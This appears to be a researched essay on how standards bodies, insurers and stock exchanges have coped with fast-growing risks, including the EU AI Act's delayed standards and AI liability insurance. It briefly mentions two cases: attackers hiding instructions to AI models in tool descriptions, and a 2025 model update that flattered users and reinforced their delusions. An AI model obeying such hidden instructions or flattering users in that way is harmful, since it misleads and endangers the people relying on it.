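The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It states most of these duties in general terms. For instance, a provider must have a quality management system and must manage risks throughout the AI system's life. The EU leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

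Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but if a company does so, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Companies that don't follow the standard have to show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

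The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for them fell behind. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) reports that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission moved it to August 2025, which they also missed.

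A newsletter by adamleonsmith gives some of the reasons. The joint committee responsible, JTC 21, was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it had to consult widely and reach consensus. In some areas the Commission was also asking it to standardise methods that nobody had yet established. Unlike a disagreement over screw threads, the lack of a reliable method cannot be resolved by holding more meetings.

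In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked the committee to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that these drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Supporters pointed out that the public could still comment on the drafts. Critics, including some of the people writing the standards, said that a smaller group and shorter stages would weaken consensus.

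By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had got through the whole process. A draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out to national members for comment in October 2025. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The process took 41 months from the Commission's request, and 29 of those months passed before the draft went out for comment.

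By then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, had postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the delay was a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It lists the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons.

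The delay also has a lasting effect. A high-risk system put on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, so each month of delay exempts more systems.

The European standards system broke, at least temporarily, in the sense that it stopped doing its job. Lawmakers had to suspend the duties that its standards were supposed to explain. The system may recover, since the other standards are still in development and companies have until December 2027 to comply. But by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies to a code of practice instead, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

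Speeding up the committee could also make it less accountable, and standards written by a small group in private would be harder to defend as part of European law. An organisation that had been writing a report on the process asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about who sat on the committee. It then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's office announced on 27 November that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

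### Faster routes

Companies have agreed on other AI standards much faster. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools such as databases and calendars. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors if each pair needs its own. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, so the total falls to 10 + 100 = 110. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects.

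Companies could use the protocol without a committee's approval, and they had few older connectors to replace. The protocol also only had to work, whereas a standard on bias in hiring has to specify how much unfairness is acceptable and how to measure it. Employers, job applicants and software companies have good reasons to disagree about both.

Security was neglected in the agent protocol, as it had been in the early Internet. The protocol's first version had no standard way to check whether a user was allowed to connect to a tool. Anthropic added one in March 2025. The next month, security researchers showed that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI model in a tool's description. Publishing the protocol early let people find these problems quickly, but some people were already using it for real work.

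The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards, has tried to speed up the formal route. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff collect suggestions from anyone interested and write a "zero draft", which they offer to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included how to document AI models and data, and how to test AI systems.

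A zero draft could save time and bring in people who cannot spend years in committee meetings. It would help most where committees lose time writing a first text, and less where they lose it to disagreement, since members could reopen every question the draft had settled and would still have to vote.

| | Hose couplings | First Internet protocols | IPv6 | AI Act standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow step | Cities deciding to convert | Writing and testing programs | Networks replacing or duplicating old systems | Committee drafting and consensus |
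| Growth of the load | About 600 kinds of coupling by 1904; growth rate unknown | Connected computers doubled about every 11 months, 1981–93 | The same growth, and later billions of devices | Length of task AI can do doubled about every 7 months, and more recently every 3.6 |
| Time to a remedy | 33 years to a lasting standard; conversion unfinished after a century | About 9 years from the first design to the ARPANET switch | A few years to agree; replacement unfinished after 30 | 41 months to the first standard; others unfinished |
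| Cost | A slightly weaker thread; about $1 to $3 per fitting in two cities | Weak security | Two systems to run at once | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months |

### Specific or lasting

Critics of AI standards often argue that a standard naming particular tests and pass marks may be out of date before most companies have adopted it, while one without such details lasts longer but gives engineers little guidance.

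The European experience partly supports them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the new standard covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. A company could apply such rules to almost any model, so they should go out of date slowly. But a company can have well-organised procedures and still sell an inaccurate system. The six drafts that needed rescuing dealt more directly with whether a system is trustworthy or biased, where the technology and the methods for testing it are changing fastest.

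The older cases show that a specific standard can last. The 1905 hose thread is specified to a fraction of an inch and is still current, and networks still use the Internet Protocol of 1981. Both standards cover only the point where two things connect, so manufacturers could improve fire engines and computers without changing the standards. It is much harder to write a specific standard that lasts when it must define whether the product itself is good enough. The boiler test did this for decades, but boilers changed slowly.

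*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting round the dilemma by dividing a standard into parts. Each AI system would come with a machine-readable file listing its intended use, training data, energy consumption, known limitations and results on tests for bias. The file's format would change only every few years, while separate modules for particular industries could change faster. The standard would specify what a developer has to demonstrate, but not how to achieve it. Regulators in different countries could then read the same file and apply their own pass marks.

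This works well for the file format, which is a point of connection like a hose thread, but less well for the tests themselves. Wasi and colleagues accept that a digital signature can prove that nobody altered a result but not that the developer chose a fair test, so independent auditors would have to repeat some tests. They also concede that frequent updates could wear companies out and force them to renew their certificates repeatedly.

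European law would add a further delay. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If a module took as long and a new version came out every six months, each version would have legal effect for only three months before the next was ready. The Commission could shorten its review, but would then have less time to check whether a private committee had weakened the law.

Insurers could update specific standards without waiting for a government to approve each version. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for AI agents that prescribe particular safeguards, with regular audits and revisions as new kinds of failure appear. The proposal is modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity. An insurer can make a new safeguard a condition of cover when a policy is renewed,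 and it has a reason to keep the standard up to date because it pays when the safeguards fail. But this only works if insurers are willing to cover AI agents.

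## Nuclear accidents and AI losses: where private insurance stops

Insurers will cover AI agents only if they can charge enough to pay the claims without driving customers away. This is easiest when an insurer has many similar customers whose losses are largely independent, a record of past losses from which to estimate future ones, and enough money to pay the claims in the worst possible year. Car insurance meets all three conditions. Nuclear power met none in the 1950s, and AI agents meet them only in part.

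### Independent losses and shared failures

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per business, or $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the insurer will receive about 100 claims a year, and the number will rarely be far from that. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is

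$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 million

An insurer with $14 million available would almost never run short.

Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in the model that hits them all at once. Each business still has a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and the expected total is still $10 million. But on average, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The standard deviation is about $100 million, and adding customers increases the loss in the bad year.

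The insurer must have that $1 billion ready, and the investors who provide it will want payment for the risk of losing it. If they want 8% a year on top of what safe bonds pay, the premiums are very different:

| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per customer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Money the insurer needs available | $14 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per customer, before running costs | About $1,030 | About $8,330 |

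Few businesses would pay more than eight times their expected loss. Most real risks combine independent mishaps with shared faults. Even if independent mishaps caused nine-tenths of the expected loss, the insurer would still need about $1 billion to cover both. It could instead exclude the shared fault and cover everything else cheaply, as insurers did with nuclear accidents.

### The Price-Anderson Act

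Congress first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954. No commercial plants had been built, so there was no record of losses. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Experts put the chance of a major accident at anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Even if every major accident did the full $7 billion of damage, the expected cost per reactor could have been anywhere from $7 to $70,000 a year.

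The possible size of the loss was a bigger obstacle. Insurers formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of the risk, and together offered $60 million per plant. This was a record for a single risk, but less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made the reactors, told Congress they would not risk their whole companies on the uninsured losses.

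Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which divided the cost of an accident into layers:

1. The plant's owner bought all the private cover available, and the insurers paid the first $60 million.
2. The federal government paid the next $500 million, whichever company was legally responsible. This promise was an indemnity, and owners paid an annual fee for it.
3. Nobody owed anything above $560 million. Congress could vote more money for the victims, but did not have to.

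The cap on compensation for victims stayed at $560 million for 25 years while consumer prices more than tripled, so its real value fell by about 70%.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with the industry's. If an accident used up the private cover, every reactor owner would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after a loss. By late 1982 the country had 80 licensed reactors, so the premiums could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of private cover, that reached the old cap, and the government's indemnity ended for commercial plants.

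The amounts have grown a good deal since then. The table's 2004 figures come from GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), and its current figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| | 1957 | 1982 | 2004 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cover per site | $60 million | $160 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium, per reactor | None | $5 million | $95.8 million | About $158 million |
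| Government indemnity | $500 million | None | None | None |
| Total | $560 million | $560 million | About $10 billion | Over $16 billion |

The 2025 total includes a 5% surcharge that owners would pay if claims exceeded the first two layers. If the surcharge ran out too, Congress would decide whether to provide more. Victims could also wait a long time for payment because the amount owners owe each year is capped. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the cap at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full premium would take more than six years.

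Retrospective premiums remove two of the conditions for insurance. Owners don't have to agree on how likely an accident is, since they pay nothing until one happens, and nobody has to hold $15 billion in reserve. But the arrangement works only if the owners can still pay after an accident.

The largest claims so far came from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days. The insurance pools later reimbursed lost wages and settled a class action by local residents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they had paid about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover available at the time of the accident. No American accident has reached the second layer, so its retrospective premiums remain untested.

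### How much the cap is worth

Supporters say the Act made both the insurance and the industry possible. The Congressional Research Service (2018) called the liability limits crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s. The public also gained, since accident victims might otherwise have received very little from a bankrupt utility.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any loss above it, and they argue that it gives the owner less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety system costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one in 20,000. It prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But the owner's retrospective premium is at most about $158 million, so the system saves the owner only about $7,900 a year in expected premiums. The lower chance of losing a $10 billion plant saves the owner another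 $500,000 a year. Unless a regulator required the system, the owner would save money by going without it.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000.

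Estimates of the subsidy differ mainly because nobody has enough data on very large accidents. Dubin and Rothwell inferred the risk of large accidents from the price of insurance against smaller losses, so their estimate depends heavily on how quickly they assumed the risk falls as the damage rises. If an accident would cost $100 billion more than the cap, the subsidy is $5 million per reactor a year when the annual odds are one in 20,000, but $100,000 when they are one in a million. Estimates also depend on what would happen without the Act, since a bankrupt company could not pay for all the damage and part of the supposed subsidy would exist anyway.

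Losses from the 2011 Fukushima accident far exceeded the American cap on liability. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation alone at 7.9 trillion yen, then roughly $70 billion. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the operator could not have paid this by itself, and the government set up a fund to keep it in business. Removing the American cap might therefore do less to make owners careful than critics hope.

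### Utilities that inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, utilities had a stronger reason to worry about each other's plants, because another accident could cost every owner a retrospective premium and bring stricter rules and public opposition for the whole industry. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers, some from other utilities, to inspect each plant. It also accredits training and collects fault reports so that every plant can learn from them.

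The utilities also insure their own plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. It is the only company that currently provides the cover the NRC requires for cleaning up each site, which must be at least $1.06 billion. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, about 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Nuclear insurers also charge lower premiums to plants with good safety reports. Trout and colleagues report that premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' findings.

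Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In 1988 INPO told the owner's directors that management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left.

Trout and colleagues credit INPO and the mutual with much of the sharp fall in serious incidents since 1979. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the industry's own efforts. Because most utilities had local monopolies, they could also share information about faults without helping a competitor, an advantage that AI companies lack.

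### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Many businesses have some AI insurance they didn't ask for. An ordinary liability policy that doesn't mention AI may cover harm caused by a chatbot, as it would cover harm caused by an employee. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Trout and colleagues, it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, and insurers had not priced it.

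Legal claims over AI are getting larger. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to honour it. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results that the company said had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% on 2024. Even so, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini 2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described claims so far as very limited.

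Insurers worry more about failures that hit many businesses at once, because three companies supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses use. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users and reinforce their delusions, then withdrew it about a week later. Many businesses can switch to another supplier's model if theirs fails, but they have to notice the fault first.

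In January 2026 American insurers gained three standard exclusions for generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording, wrote them for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only injury and damage from products and completed work. Several insurers have also filed their own wording, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions they have received. It is less clear how many customers will end up with an exclusion, because insurers can file one long before they use it.

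The wording could cause years of disputes. It covers any system that can learn from data and produce content or responses, so it applies equally to a program that drafts letters and an agent that moves money. Marsh's executives argue that AI will soon play some part in most business losses and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution. For example, if a delivery van hits a pedestrian on a route that AI planned, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from AI. Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance, but its objection is reasonable.

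Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson Act covers the public's claims. Nothing similar exists for AI, so each AI exclusion leaves a gap unless the customer buys separate cover. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that these gaps could make businesses slower to use AI. Some British insurers, however, now state in their policies that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

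### Policies that come with tests

A few insurers sell policies for specific AI failures, such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies pay up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times too small for the largest users. They think coverage in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on policy wording and tests.

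Some of this cover depends on audits. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires an agent to pass performance tests every quarter, and its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, revises the standard just as often. The company employs Trout and two of the other authors, so they have a commercial interest in this approach. They disclose this interest and list the standard's drawbacks, including the burden of meeting requirements that keep changing.

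Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums from test results and live records of use. In simplified form,

premium = (cost of a failure × chance of failure per use × number of uses) / (1 − profit margin)

with adjustments for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of shared failures. Suppose an agent handles a million customer calls a year, tests find one harmful mistake per 100,000 calls, and a mistake costs $2,000 on average. The expected loss is $20,000, and with a 20% margin the premium is $25,000. If the customer starts sending the agent three million calls, the premium should triple. A traditional insurer might not find out until the annual renewal, but one with access to the AI company's usage records could adjust the price the same day.

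Software could do most of this work. It could run the tests, count the calls, and warn the insurer when a customer turned off a safety filter. Cyber insurers, which once relied on long questionnaires, already scan applicants' systems from outside in minutes.

It is less certain that monitoring prevents losses. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a smaller share of their premiums than the least successful quarter, and that the gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. They see this as evidence that careful selection and advice work. But they sorted the insurers by how much each had paid out, so luck would produce a gap even if every insurer were equally careful. A German survey found that insured businesses' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy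 rose by 250%. But the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### Why the loss record cannot keep up

Tests can quickly measure how often a model makes common mistakes, but measuring the rate of rare disasters takes much longer. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent years of use, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, with 95% confidence. If 10,000 businesses each use a model for four months before its developer replaces it, they accumulate about 3,333 years of use. If none has had a serious failure of its own in that time, the risk for each business is probably below one in 1,100 a year.

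The insurer has watched one model for four months without seeing a fault that hit every business at once. It can conclude only that the rate of such faults is probably below nine a year. Having more customers doesn't improve the estimate, because they all use the same model. When a new model arrives, the insurer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

Trout and colleagues find some encouragement in the history of nuclear insurance. In the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious reactor accident at about one in 400 a year, while a government study estimated one in 20,000. Later experience showed that the insurers were roughly right. They had little data, but they employed engineers who visited the plants. Reactors also change slowly, so an engineer's findings stay useful for years, as an inspector's did for a steam boiler. But claims data on AI can take a year or more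 to reach the people who set prices. At the latest pace METR has measured, the tasks AI can do become about ten times as long in that time.

Courts will also take time to decide what the policies mean. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The same question would arise under an AI policy if a faulty model gave thousands of customers the same bad advice. A $10 million limit per event might apply once to all the claims, or separately to each.

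| | Nuclear accidents | AI losses |
|---|---|---|
| Slow step | Building a loss record and a large enough fund | Building a loss record before the model changes; settling disputes over wording |
| Growth of the load | From 1 American power reactor in 1957 to 71 in 1980 | Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025 |
| Time to a remedy | 3 years from private ownership to the Act; 25 more until the industry replaced the government's indemnity | None yet for catastrophic losses |
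| Cost | A cap on compensation; a subsidy of perhaps $0.6 million to $22 million a year per reactor | Gaps in cover; policy limits of about $50 million |

### Proposals for a larger fund

Anthropic warns in its filing to sell shares to the public that its insurance policies may not cover a catastrophic incident, according to Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could handle a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer almost no coverage above $50 billion.

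AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the law should make AI developers carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state makes car owners do. Insurers would then lose money if they judged a developer's safety badly. This could work well for losses that insurers will cover. But if the law required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered only $50 million, the requirement would in effect ban the developer from operating. A lower requirement would leave most of the losses from a disaster uninsured. Compulsory insurance also pays only what the developer legally owes, and American law on that is unsettled. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, and that this is likely to start fights over who pays.

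Other proposals would make AI companies pay for one another's disasters. One on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would charge the rest of the industry for damage that the responsible company couldn't afford. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would have a reason to stop the others from acting recklessly, as utilities did after Three Mile Island.

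AI companies could agree to a retrospective premium without a loss record, but it would be much harder to collect from them than from nuclear operators. The nuclear industry's $15 billion comes to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. Three AI companies would have to pay $5 billion each to raise the same sum, possibly just after a disaster had cut demand for all their products. They also compete directly with one another, so a reviewer from one company might learn another's secrets, and a company could call for tighter standards mainly to slow a rival down.

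*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and a federal guarantee for the rarest and largest losses. Taxpayers would therefore bear the largest losses, as they did under the indemnity of 1957. Supporters of a guarantee point to 2001, when insurers withdrew cover for terrorism and some large building projects stopped until the federal government backed the insurance. Critics can point to evidence that this backing has made policyholders less careful. A government could demand safety tests in return for its guarantee, but it would need people able to judge the results.

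*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a cheaper first step. The federal government already makes insurers estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and it could do the same for AI disasters. Insurers would have to find out how much silent cover they had sold and how many of their customers depended on the same model. They could probably estimate the cost of a given disaster fairly well, but their guesses about how likely it was might be as far apart as the experts' were in 1957. They would also have to repeat the estimates whenever a new model made different disasters possible.

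## Stock exchanges: the paperwork crisis and the flash crash

A stock exchange normally has to accept every valid order to buy or sell, whereas an insurer can turn away a risk it cannot price. American exchanges have twice failed to cope with faster trading. In 1968 brokers' clerks could not move paper share certificates quickly enough, and the exchanges closed on Wednesdays for half a year. On 6 May 2010, when computers did most of the trading, share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour.

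### Settling a trade on paper

After two brokers agree on a trade, the seller still has to deliver the shares and the buyer has to pay. This is settlement. In the 1960s it depended on paper certificates, as Wells (2000), in *Certificates and Computers*, describes:

1. Two brokers agreed on a price, either on an exchange floor or, for "over-the-counter" shares, by telephone.
2. The seller's broker found the certificates and made sure the owner had signed them and a notary had witnessed the signature.
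3. The broker delivered them to the buyer's broker within four days, which the exchanges later extended to five.
4. The buyer's broker sent them to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued new certificates.
5. Both brokers updated one set of books for cash and another for securities. The second had to balance for each company separately, since spare Ford shares could not make up for missing General Motors shares.

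One trade could take up to 68 steps when listed in full detail. Certificates rarely covered more than 100 shares, so selling 500 shares usually involved five certificates.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded five million shares a day in 1965. A study it commissioned that year predicted ten million by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed 12 million in 1968, doubling about every 2.4 years. Time's *Wall Street* reported an average of 14 million after 1 April 1968, when hopes of peace in Vietnam set off a rally.

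By May 1968 the exchange's members employed 28,000 clerks, 6,000 more than eighteen months earlier, and the exchange estimated that they needed another 9,000. Tired and inexperienced clerks made more mistakes, and every mistake created more work. About half the clerks left each year, so brokers kept losing people they had just trained, whereas high turnover had helped telephone companies replace their operators.

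Brokers called a late delivery a "fail". The NYSE first counted its members' fails in April 1968 and found $2.67 billion, which rose to $4.12 billion by December. Over-the-counter shares made up as much as three-quarters of the fails more than 30 days old, because each over-the-counter trade needed its own delivery, usually by post. Many customers would not pay until their certificates arrived, so brokers had to borrow the money.

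Some firms lost track of securities they held or owed. In May 1968 Lehman Brothers discovered that it held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not identify, and that it owed clients $219 million of securities it could not find. It had resolved all but $7 million of these discrepancies by the end of the year.

### Closing on Wednesdays

In June 1968 the exchanges and the over-the-counter market began closing every Wednesday so clerks could catch up. DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history of the company that now settles most American share trades, quotes a participant who thought this only pushed trading into the other days. Total fails (trades not settled on time) rose by more than half between April and December, but those over 30 days old fell from $837 million in July to $620 million. Brokers with orderly records resented losing a day's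 business because of other firms' mistakes.

Brokers also bought computers, and NYSE members' spending on them rose from $28.5 million in 1966 to $100 million in 1969. Many firms stopped keeping records by hand as soon as the new system started, and a few dismissed their senior clerks, so they had nothing to fall back on when the system failed. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that did not work and had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts. Even when the computers worked, someone still had to carry the paper certificates between firms.

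The exchanges reopened on Wednesdays in January 1969, with shorter hours. Trading fell by 7% that year, which helped clerks clear the backlog. But brokers' commission income fell by 21% while they were still paying for the extra staff, offices and computers. As they tidied their books, they found old losses. Errors and bad debts cost NYSE members $280 million from 1968 to 1970, compared with $13 million in 1965. More than 100 member firms, about one in six, merged or closed in 1969 and 1970. Financial History (2025) puts the number of lost brokerages at over 160, which may include firms outside the NYSE.

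The NYSE was responsible for checking that its members had enough capital, but it decided to be lenient. Its president, Robert Haack, later said that strict enforcement would probably have put half of Wall Street out of business. The exchange had only $55 million to protect the customers of failed firms, including $30 million it had saved for a new building. In October 1970 the accountants of Goodbody & Co., one of the largest brokers, found about $7.5 million of debts that a computer fault had concealed. The exchange could not afford to let the firm fail, so it persuaded Merrill Lynch to take it over and promised to cover up to $20 million of hidden losses. Merrill later estimated the losses at $24.3 million.

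### A fund, a vault and a way to cancel trades out

In December 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) to return customers' property if a broker failed, initially up to $50,000 of securities and $20,000 of cash. A levy on brokers paid for it, with a $1 billion credit line from the Treasury in reserve. SIPC also helped settlement. Without it, customers who feared that their broker would fail might have demanded their certificates, and brokers would have had to move all that paper again. In return, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, gained clear authority over brokers' capital.

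The NYSE had begun planning a Central Certificate Service in 1964. It would hold brokers' certificates in a central vault and transfer ownership by changing an entry in its books. But many state laws required an actual certificate, and the last states did not accept a book entry as delivery until 1968. The service opened in February 1969, stopped taking new deposits the next month because of software faults, and did not fully resume until August. By 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75%. The Depository Trust Company replaced it in 1973.

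The vault made each delivery easier, and netting reduced the number of deliveries. Suppose three brokers make six trades in the same share in one day:

| Seller | Buyer | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1,000 |
| B | C | 900 |
| C | A | 800 |
| B | A | 400 |
| A | C | 300 |
| C | B | 200 |

If they settled each trade separately, they would move 3,600 shares, or 36 certificates. A clearing house instead works out

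net position = shares bought − shares sold

for each broker. A and B each bought 1,200 and sold 1,300, so each owes 100. C bought 1,200 and sold 1,000, so it should receive 200. A and B each send C one certificate. If every trade was at $50 a share, C pays $10,000 in total, whereas separate settlement would have involved $180,000 of payments.

The exchanges' clearing houses already netted trades in the 1960s, but over-the-counter trades were not netted nationally until 1972, when a computer network could collect them from dealers across the country. Today's clearing house also guarantees each trade by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, according to DTCC's *CNS*. DTCC reports that in 2020 netting reduced an average day's $1.77 trillion in trades to just under $38 billion in payments.

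The guarantee concentrates risk in the clearing house, which therefore demands collateral from brokers. In January 2021, when shares of the retailer GameStop surged, the clearing house asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion more, and Robinhood stopped its customers from buying several popular shares.

The new system had its first real test in late February 1971, when a holiday forced the markets to settle two days' trades at once, and brokers coped. In March, the busiest month the NYSE had ever had, fails fell slightly. By the late 1990s trading volume was 50 to 100 times what it had been thirty years earlier. Much smaller growth had broken settlement in 1968, but the reformed system kept up because brokers no longer needed more paper and clerks for every extra trade.

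### Minute by minute on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for E-mini futures. These are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and each was then worth about $55,000. By 2010 some firms, known as high-frequency traders, were using computers to buy and sell these contracts thousands of times a day without holding many at once.

The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The summary of their joint report, which Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints, gives this sequence in New York time:

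| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated; the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
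| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, and some trade at one cent |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund's software was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the software sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken it more than five hours.

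*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the pause worked. The exchange's computer paused trading if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. It then held an auction to find a new starting price.

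CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it. The fund's software kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the fund stopping. But with only one such event, nobody can rule out that buyers were about to return anyway.

Five seconds was long enough for traders and their software to put in new buy orders, but not for anyone to find out what had gone wrong. In the share market, though, staff had to find out, because many trading firms' systems had shut off automatically when prices moved too far. They had to check whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel the firms' trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms traded by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

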